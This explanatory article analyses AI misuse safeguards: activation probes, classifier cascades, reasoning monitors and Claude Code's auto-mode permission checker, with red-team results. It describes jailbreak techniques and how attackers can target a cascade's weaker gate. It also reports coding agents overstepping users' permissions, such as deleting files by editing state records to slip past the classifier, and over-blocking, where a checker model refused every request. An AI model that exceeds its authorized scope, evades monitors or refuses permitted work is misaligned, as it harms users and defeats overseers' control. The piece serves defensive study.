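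Content can also reach the reasoning monitor because it seems harmful. In higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI runs activation classifiers that look for signs that the model is about to produce something dangerous. They can pause a reply mid-stream, and they send concerning conversations to the reasoning monitor, so the system can catch harmful content that the topic gate missed. OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

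These changes don't apply to every model. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper models that followed Astra, use the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts, so GPT-6 Luna presumably lacks the activation classifiers. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed newer documents, including a card for GPT-6 Cyber, but no card for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Recall from end to end

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported the recall of the whole hierarchy instead of separate figures for its parts. This avoids the multiplication problem, since a harmful example counts as a miss if either the topic gate or the reasoning monitor fails to flag it. The test set combined borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from production, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behavior not yet seen in production. The last column below is the overall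 recall, calculated by assuming that misses on prompts and on the model's replies are independent.

| | Prompts | Replies | Overall | Overall if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

OpenAI doesn't define "overall", but the figures fit a rule that counts an exchange as caught if the system flags either the prompt or the reply. If all three columns cover the same examples, the misses overlap heavily. In biology, scanning both prompts and replies still catches about five percentage points more than scanning replies alone. In cybersecurity, it adds less than one point, because when the system misses a harmful reply, it has nearly always missed the prompt as well.

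Extra scans of the same exchange therefore help much less than one would expect from their number, probably because whatever hides the purpose of a prompt also hides the purpose of the reply. We can't tell from the overall figures whether the topic gate or the reasoning monitor is responsible for the misses. OpenAI needs a better gate if the current one failed to recognize the missed 19.4% as cybersecurity, but a better gate won't help if those examples reached the monitor and it classified them as acceptable.

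The test set is deliberately difficult, so ordinary harmful requests may be easier to catch, but new attacks may be harder. In a separate early test on more advanced biological threats, the GPT-5.6 safeguards had a recall of 93.5% on important prompts from red-teamers.

For Astra, OpenAI again measures the hierarchy end to end. It describes the reasoning monitor's offline performance as comparable to GPT-5.5's, so any large improvement since GPT-5.5 would have to come from the classifiers in front of the monitor or from the model's own refusals.

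### What testers found

Before releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI asked 16 people with relevant doctorates and red-teaming experience to extract dangerous biological information. They submitted 179 sets of conversations, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was allowed.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, also tested ChatGPT agent, spending 40 hours over two weeks. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some but not all layers of defense. It noted that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring while the agent reasoned and used tools, which made monitoring "a potential single point of failure". This remark applies to the monitoring as a whole, not only to the topic classifier. Overall, FAR.AI considered monitoring the reasoning more robust than checking only the final output,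 and found ChatGPT agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched them all. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that, in the same collaboration, the institute also found configuration errors that could let malicious content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. Testing a classifier on stored examples would not reveal such errors, because the classifier always runs in those tests.

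UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end of the most intensive period of testing, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. Those flags would probably have gotten an ordinary attacker banned before finishing, but OpenAI had turned off bans for the institute's testers. The testers could also read the reasoning monitor's chain of thought, which outsiders can't see.

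Cyber misuse has been harder to block. UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't check the final setup because the version it received had a configuration problem. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, and expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks it received. It doesn't say whether they got past the topic classifiers, the reasoning monitor or both.

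OpenAI's own attack on GPT-5.6 Sol gives some idea of how much the safeguards help once a jailbreak has defeated the model's refusals. Using the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, when the safeguards could not block anything. It solved 10.0% with blocking on, and none after further mitigations. A task can involve hundreds of tool calls, which gives the system many chances to stop it. The final result is for one known attack that OpenAI had specifically worked to defeat.

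Four private organizations later tested Astra and received feedback on which part of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. OpenAI reports that they found no jailbreak that both unlocked prohibited help and met OpenAI's criteria for preserving the model's ability. OpenAI's own searches did find new techniques that obtained help with developing exploits. It added mitigations for those techniques, then continued testing the mitigations against adapted attacks.

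## Activation probes and small classifiers as the first stage

Anthropic's gate checks for harm rather than a topic, which a larger model would normally do better. An activation probe makes this check practical with little extra compute because it reuses the guarded model's own internal computations.

### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which carry information about that token and the text before it. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

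*z*ₜ = *w* · *x*ₜ + *b*

Here *x*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, *w* is the list of weights, and *b* is a constant. Training on exchanges labeled harmful or harmless sets *w* and *b*. The total, *z*ₜ, is a logit, which the logistic function converts to a probability. A logit of 0 means 50%, and a logit of 3 means about 95%.

An activation probe takes very little arithmetic to run. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading 4,096 numbers at each of 46 layers needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. But only someone with access to the model's activations can run a probe.

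A single odd word can briefly push the logit up, so training averages the probe's logits over 16 consecutive tokens. In deployment, an exponential moving average replaces this window. Each new average combines the latest score with the previous average, so the system needs to store only one number. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) weights the two equally. One token scoring 0.9 among zeros then raises the average to 0.45, and three in a row raise it to 0.79.

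Averaging over the whole text is simpler, but it dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage in a long document. Kramár and colleagues hid requests for cyberattacks in very long prompts made mostly of code. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99.1% of them. A probe that used a rolling exponential average missed 1.7% but flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts. The design they chose for further tests, which learns which tokens to emphasize within ten-token windows, missed 3.0% of the harmful prompts and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless ones.

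Training has another difficulty, because the labels apply to whole exchanges while the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same innocent chemistry question, and one of them goes on to ask for a nerve agent. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a probability of 50% on the shared opening, since half of the exchanges that begin this way carry the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token's share of the training loss:

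weight of token *t* = exp(*s*ₜ / *τ*) ÷ (sum of exp(*s* / *τ*) over all tokens)

Here *s*ₜ is the smoothed logit, and *τ*, set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. If the opening has a logit of −3 and the nerve-agent passage a logit of 2, each token in the passage counts about 148 times as much as one in the opening. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalizes a confident false alarm, which suits a system where one flag can stop the reply.

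Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts by people whose attacks were not used in training. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Removing the smoothing or the weighting, or reading fewer layers, worsened the result. The probe did better than a classifier built on a small internal language model and nearly as well as one built on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more legitimate scientific requests.

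The attack success rate of 1.4% is lower than the probe's miss rate, because some attempts fail when the guarded model refuses or gives a useless answer, whatever the probe does. If only one attempt in five had drawn a harmful answer, the probe would have missed 7% of the harmful answers. The test also cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so it shows little about attacks hidden in long documents.

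### The 2025 study of cheap monitors

Before Anthropic built a probe into a full system, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared several ways to detect requests about biological weapons using little compute. They trained the detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The moving-average probe did better than a separate classifier that used about 2% as much compute as the guarded model, but worse than one that used about 9%. A copy of the guarded model with only its last layer retrained did about as well as a separate classifier that used 25% as much compute as the guarded model.

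They then put each detector in front of a much stronger classifier. With the probe or the retrained layer as the gate, the cascade cost less than a tenth as much as running the strong classifier on everything, with no significant loss of performance. The cost figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps its model details confidential.

At some settings the cascade did slightly better than the strong classifier alone, even though a weaker detector selected which inputs reached the strong one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think this happened because the two made different errors. At a low threshold, the gate screened out more of the strong classifier's false alarms than of its correct detections.

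They doubted that this benefit would hold up against attackers who target the cascade. The jailbreaks in the test came from people attacking other Claude models, with no knowledge of these detectors. Someone attacking the cascade can concentrate on the gate, which is its weaker part, because a prompt the gate classifies as harmless never reaches the stronger classifier. A gate that is only slightly worse on ordinary data could therefore give the attacker a large advantage.

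### From two classifiers to a probe-first cascade

Anthropic announced the first Constitutional Classifiers in February 2025. They are named after a written constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden content that language models use to generate training examples. One classifier read only the user's prompt, and another read only the model's reply.

Attackers exploited this separation. They disguised chemicals as food flavorings. They also scattered the pieces of a harmful question through a program and told the model to put them together, so the prompt looked like code, and they could ask for a reply with extra characters between the letters. Such tricks also make the model less capable. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues worry about this difference because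 it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

Their first remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then keeps reading the reply in that context as the model writes it. It cost 50% more to run than the original pair. To reduce the cost, they built the two-stage cascade with a small language model as the gate, and they later replaced that gate with a probe. They tested all four systems by paying people to look for jailbreaks:

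| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe-first system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

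A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions about weapons, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The first row shows a later implementation of the original design, so its refusal rate is well below the 0.38% that Anthropic first reported.

The cost formula accounts for the compute figures fairly well. The last two systems in the table both use a second stage built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Suppose running that stage on all traffic would take 64 units of compute on the table's scale. The cascade's gate used a third as much compute as its second stage and escalated 10% of traffic, so the formula gives 64 × (0.333 + 0.10), or 27.7. The probe-first system's gate uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the formula gives 64 × 0.055, or 3.5. Both results match the table.

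The estimate also separates the effect of gating from the effect of better models. Newer models and more efficient software reduce compute from the exchange classifier's 150 to 64, and the gate reduces it further to 27.8. Cunningham and colleagues credit the newer second stage with a threefold saving, which would put its compute at 50. By either estimate, the first gate reduced compute less than the improvements to the classifier behind it did. The probe made a much bigger difference, because the language-model gate had itself become the largest use of compute.

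In the probe-first system, the final score for an escalated exchange gives the probe's logit a weight of 0.55 and the classifier's 0.45. If an attacker's disguise lowers the probe's logit, the system is less likely to escalate the exchange, and the final score is lower if it does. The classifier's logit has to be about 1.2 points higher to offset each point that the disguise takes off the probe's.

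### How much the red-teaming shows

In a million live exchanges, the probe-first system would escalate about 55,000 and flag about 500 for refusal. The other 945,000, or 94.5%, would not reach the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues give no miss rate for that group or for live traffic as a whole.

Red-teaming measures how hard it is to find a reusable attack. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe-first system and found only one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions in enough detail. Testers found four such jailbreaks for the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours each.

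The ranking in the table depends on very few discovered vulnerabilities. If the probe-first system had been as vulnerable as the exchange classifier, 198,000 queries would have produced 1.75 vulnerabilities on average, and testers would have found one or none almost half the time. Even at the original design's rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations may understate the uncertainty because they treat queries as independent, while one person may send thousands of variations on a single idea. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the original rate, so the evidence that they improved on the original is stronger than the evidence for any ranking among them.

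The conditions also changed between tests. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with grading criteria, and paid more for universal attacks. The systems also guarded different Claude models. Some of these changes made the testing more demanding, which counts in favor of the newer systems, but the differences make the rates harder to compare.

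In the bounty program, no jailbreak of the two-stage cascade got answers to all the questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Anthropic had tuned that cascade's gate on known attacks, and Cunningham and colleagues don't explain how they chose the later probe's threshold. They found that software bugs could act as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were.

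In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of building an automated internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants together. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October, after comparing the system with bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. A low discovery rate among bounty participants is now weaker evidence of safety than it was in January 2026, because a determined attacker might use similar automation.

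### Why a probe and a text classifier make different errors

Two text classifiers trained on the same examples tend to misclassify the same inputs, even if one is larger. A probe is trained on similar examples but takes the guarded model's activations as input, so, like OpenAI's activation classifiers, it may detect the meaning of a disguised question that a small classifier would miss from the text alone. However, a text classifier can combine clues in ways that a linear probe cannot, because the probe only computes a weighted sum.

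The measurements fit this explanation. Cunningham and colleagues ranked jailbreak attempts by different detectors' scores. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier agreed less on the ranking than two text classifiers did. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku-based classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two text classifiers' scores, and used less compute. The researchers chose the best weights on the same data they used to report the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

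The probe isn't fully independent, though. In these experiments it was trained on scores from another text classifier, built on Claude Sonnet 4, so it may have learned some of that classifier's mistakes. A correlation between scores also doesn't show how often both detectors miss the same harmful exchange.

When the gate and the second stage make different errors, combining their scores improves the verdict on escalated cases, but it doesn't recover cases the gate fails to escalate. Suppose again that the gate misses 50 of 1,000 harmful requests and that the second stage would miss 200 if it read everything. If the errors are independent, the second stage would catch 40 of the gate's 50 misses. Running both on all traffic and accepting a flag from either would catch 990 requests, but a cascade never shows those 40 to the second stage. The more the two stages' errors differ, the more the system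 can gain from occasionally running the second stage on traffic the gate has passed.

In one analysis, a probe-first cascade stopped more attacks than the Haiku-based classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the compute. An operator could use some of the saved compute to lower the threshold for escalation. Doubling the share escalated from 5.5% to 11% would raise the probe-first system's relative compute from 3.5 to about 7, compared with 100 for the original system.

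### Google DeepMind's uncertain band

In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini, the larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gets only the cases in the probe's uncertain band. The cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. If all inputs were equally long, sending 8% of them to Flash, as in the setting described earlier, would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all. The larger saving must therefore come from a setting that sends Flash fewer inputs or from escalated inputs that are shorter than average.

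Weighted error puts most of its emphasis on false alarms in ordinary traffic, so a good score can hide a high miss rate for some attacks. These are the shares of attacks that the probe and Flash each missed when working alone:

| Type of attack | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually become malicious | 26.3% | 13.5% |
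| Publicly known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten as part of a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Flash does much better on the gradual conversations and the stories, so escalation could help most there. But it can help only when the probe's score falls in the uncertain band. Suppose the probe alone would miss 42 of 100 story attacks, and 30 of those 42 fall in that band. If Flash catches 20 of the 30, the cascade still misses 22. A more accurate Flash could catch at most 10 more, because the probe scores the other 12 as clearly harmless and the cascade does not escalate them.

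Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the story attacks and had to work each harmful request naturally into a narrative. An automated check confirmed that the guarded model's answers were harmful. Kramár and colleagues first had the attacking model try again after receiving feedback, but this was not significantly better than a single rewrite. They conclude that their defenses don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to them.

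Sending more cases to Flash eventually increased the cascade's weighted error. One likely reason is that Flash flagged 14.1% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, compared with 6.7% for the probe. An operator who cared more about misses would choose a wider band. The work informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini, though Kramár and colleagues don't say whether the deployed version includes a larger model. Their tests covered only users' prompts, not the model's replies.

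### Specialized detectors and general models

A larger second stage is useful mainly if it correctly classifies inputs that a specialized detector gets wrong. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) introduced the BELLS benchmark and used it to compare specialized detectors on the market with general language models. The general models, which were only asked whether a user's question was harmful, did much better overall. Some specialized detectors recognized known jailbreak patterns but caught almost none of the harmful questions asked directly or encoded in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits.

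A gate trained to recognize the style of jailbreaks could therefore pass a plainly worded dangerous request. Anthropic trains its classifiers on forbidden content as well as on disguises, so BELLS doesn't show that every small detector has this weakness. General ability also isn't enough by itself. In the Gemini tests, the smallest general model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, missed 55.4% of attacks inside very long prompts and had a higher overall weighted error than Kramár and colleagues' best probes.

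### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that look for dangerous requests and replies. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that when the cybersecurity classifiers block a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. A false alarm therefore usually gives the user a weaker answer, which is worse than the short delay of an escalation but better than a refusal. A dangerous request that the classifiers miss still goes to Fable 5. The announcement doesn't say whether a second stage reviews a flag before the system switches models.

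False alarms do less harm under this arrangement, so Anthropic could use a wide safety margin and block many requests it knew were probably harmless. The margin also limits the damage from small failures, because an attack that gets only slightly past the classifier may not produce anything dangerous. Anthropic considered a bypass found by Amazon researchers to be one of these small failures. The researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models could do the same.

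The US government nevertheless imposed export controls on the model on June 12 after learning of the report, and Anthropic suspended access for all users until July 1. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during routine programming. At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 but expected people to find other kinds.

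Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology questions to Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution and retrained it, which reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and research with both good and dangerous uses, but it published no miss rate. The 85% figure doesn't show how much of the reduction came from a better classifier, which can reduce false alarms without missing more harmful requests, and how much came from a more permissive boundary, which usually can't.

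The switching also complicates outside testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article, reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since added similar safeguards to Fable 5.1, according to its help pages. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* also describes them for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, where they affect a narrower set of requests.

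Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would pause the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. The decision concerns the filters as a whole rather than the probes in particular.

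Anthropic's interpretability team expects monitoring of activations to become more important because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so monitors that read only text may catch fewer problems (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Some of Anthropic's production monitors now rely on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

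Unwritten thinking is a bigger problem for detecting a model's own misbehavior than for detecting misuse by its users. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs an answer they can read or decode, so a text classifier has some evidence to use. A model planning an unauthorized action may leave no such evidence until it acts.

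## Fast filters in front of an AI agent's actions

A chatbot's answer usually causes harm only if someone acts on it, while an agent that runs commands can cause harm directly, sometimes within a second. Anthropic's chat safeguards can stop a dangerous reply halfway through, but stopping a deletion halfway may not help much. Asynchronous monitors, which review an agent's session without holding up its actions, might catch a leaked password in time for someone to change it, but they can't restore a database that has no backup.

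Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, test systems that approve agents' actions, and weight each wrongly allowed action by whether it is reversible and whom it affects. An unneeded file read has a weight of 1, and an irreversible action that affects other people or moves money has a weight of 27. They chose these weights by judgment rather than measurement. They also test the systems on actions the agent never proposed, because a permissive gate can look safe when the agent behaves well.

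An agent may make hundreds of decisions in a session, so small error rates add up. At the rates Anthropic reports for Claude Code, a gate that reviews 200 harmless commands has about a 55% chance of wrongly blocking at least one. If the agent oversteps five times, there is about a 61% chance that at least one of those actions gets past the gate. Both calculations treat the errors as independent, though one ambiguous instruction may cause the same error repeatedly.

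A command's text also may not show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs "make clean" to remove old build files. The command follows instructions in a project file, so it could delete only the build files in one project but the source code and its history in another. A gate that sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

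### How auto mode handles an action

Claude Code originally asked users to approve most commands and file changes. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic concluded that many had stopped paying close attention. Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it generally available in July.

In the design that Anthropic described in March, each action goes through up to four steps:

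1. Claude Code checks a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as file search, along with any rules the user has set. Actions that these allow run immediately. Auto mode suspends very broad user rules, such as one allowing any Python script, because they would hide the most dangerous commands from the classifier.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately. This keeps routine coding fast, and users can review the edits through version control.
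3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. The fast filter answers with a single token, and its instructions tell it to "err on the side of blocking".
4. If the filter flags the action, the second stage reasons about the same input. Only the final instruction differs, so the system can reuse nearly all the computation it has already done on the input.

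The first two steps are also a triage gate, but they use fixed rules instead of a risk score. If they allow an action, neither the filter nor the reasoning runs on it.

If the second stage blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task, so a false alarm usually just means one retry. But Claude may try something worse, so after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

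Anthropic's current documentation describes the same basic order but adds exceptions. For example, edits to certain protected files now go to the classifier even when the files are inside the project. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. In an optional setting called Code Mode, the classifier reviews a program once before it runs, but not the individual tool calls that the program makes.

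### What the classifier sees

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages because they might mislead the classifier into a bad decision, for instance with a claim that the user had already approved a deletion. It also removes tool results, since a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker.

This leaves the classifier without some useful evidence. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's number in a search result or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation after testing alternatives. Including the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching real overstepping. Given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest cases but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

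A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they seem to contain an attempt to hijack the agent. To succeed, an attack that gets past the probe must also make the agent propose an action that the classifier accepts.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code now also gives the classifier the project's standing instructions to Claude and indicates whether a command such as "git reset --hard" would discard unsaved work. The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". Because it rereads the conversation each time, it can miss a limit if Claude Code condenses a long session and drops the message that stated it.

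### Most misses come from the reasoning stage

Anthropic published error rates for the filter alone and for both stages together:

| Test set | Measure | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overstepped the user's wishes | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

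The second stage removes about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but Anthropic acknowledges that it also lets more dangerous actions through. Of every 100 oversteps like those in the test, the filter would miss about seven and escalate the other 93, and the second stage would then clear about 10 of those. The second stage therefore causes most of the roughly 17 misses, and a perfect filter could prevent at most seven.

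The 17% is nine of the 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used these 52 cases to tune the filter, so its miss rate may be higher than 6.6% on new cases. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, but the default is now Sonnet 5.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and Claude might overwrite the branch's history. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorize it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

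The second stage's careful reasoning may be especially prone to this mistake. The filter can block an action because it looks dangerous, but the second stage has to decide whether something in the conversation excuses the action, and a long conversation often contains something that seems to excuse it.

### Independent tests with ambiguous instructions

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted targets were not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, and its classifier missed 70.3% of the ones it reviewed. These figures imply that about 36% of such actions never reached the classifier, so even a perfect classifier would have caught only about 64%.

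Those actions skipped the classifier because they were edits inside the project. When the agents lacked the command they expected to use for deleting old files, they often achieved the same effect by editing the files that recorded the system's state. The rule for project edits is based on the assumption that dangerous actions usually go through the shell, but these actions didn't.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) reports tests from November that ran the same tasks on newer versions of three coding agents. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, or 54%. The checkers in OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 93% and 80%. Each checker judged its own agent's actions, so the three rates aren't directly comparable. Claude Code's checker also blocked 37% of authorized actions, and it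 showed no statistically significant ability to tell authorized actions from out-of-scope ones.

Much of the problem was missing information. Across the three agents, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor any earlier tool result. A user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying that it may delete only the user's own. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its false-positive rate from 42% to 2%. The starting figure is 67% instead of 54% because the classifier's answers vary between runs. In three runs on the same 24 actions, it missed 13, 10 and 16.

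A stronger model didn't solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code's checks on Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from ten to one, but only because the model refused all 197 second-stage requests and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False alarms on a separate set of 224 authorized actions rose from 23 to 134. When the rules were stated from the start, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. But the added rules were complete and correct, which users' own rules may not be.

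Wu and colleagues propose running commands with hidden effects before judging them. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. It reports which files changed and what the command tried to contact, and a language model then decides whether to keep or discard the result. On tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly destroyed files, replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. On a broader benchmark, the share fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

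Both systems used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to make the decisions, so these results compare designs and don't measure the classifier that Anthropic deploys. Caper would also have trouble with a program that detects the test environment and waits to do its damage.

### The decision to make auto mode the default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It later extended the default to terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, though users and administrators can choose another mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that auto mode is at least as safe as the way people typically use approval prompts, 97% of which they were accepting by then.

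The most direct evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about approvals. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, the testers blocked only six. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

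This is good evidence that a classifier can outperform a person who is clicking through prompts, but weaker evidence about people protecting their own work, because the testers had little to lose in an environment built for the study. Plainly dangerous commands are also easier for a classifier to catch than the ambiguous ones that caused most of its known misses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

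The second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

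These percentages describe flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose the pipeline flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 automatic ones. At the rates above, about six manual sessions and seven automatic ones would be harmful, so auto mode would no longer look safer. If the pipeline flagged both kinds equally often, the reported gap would hold. Anthropic doesn't say how often the pipeline flagged each kind or what led it to flag a session. Auto mode was also opt-in at the time, and users who chose it may have worked on different tasks. On the other hand, auto mode sessions can run longer, which gives the agent more chances to do harm.

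Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

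In another outside test, Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with planted instructions. None of its 720 attempts worked on any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test mainly measured the models' own resistance to these attacks rather than the gate's effect. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a researcher had gotten Claude Code to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts, and that Anthropic said the behavior was working as designed.

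### A fast path that can only block

Claude Code's filter can let an action run without further review. *ALRPHFS* (Xiang, Zhang and Chen, 2025) describes a defense for agents in which the fast stage can only block, and everything it doesn't block goes on to slower reasoning.

The fast stage compares each request or action with a library of risk patterns, which are short general descriptions of how agents go wrong. For example, one record shows an agent obeying an email asking it to give a stranger permanent access to a smart lock. The matching pattern describes following an outsider's instructions to grant unauthorized access. Xiang and colleagues drew the first patterns from a public collection of agent sessions. A language model then repeatedly generated new attacks, and the system revised the library whenever one got through. To reduce false alarms, the researchers also added harmless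 cases that resembled attacks.

The match score combines shared keywords with similarity of meaning:

*s* = *α* × keyword score + (1 − *α*) × similarity of meaning

Here *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. If the score *s* is above a threshold, the system blocks the action immediately. If *s* is low or ambiguous, the action goes to the slow path, where a language model blocks clearly harmful actions and allows clearly safe ones. If it can't classify an action as either, it lets the action run with later monitoring if it is reversible or low-risk, but investigates first if it is irreversible or high-risk.

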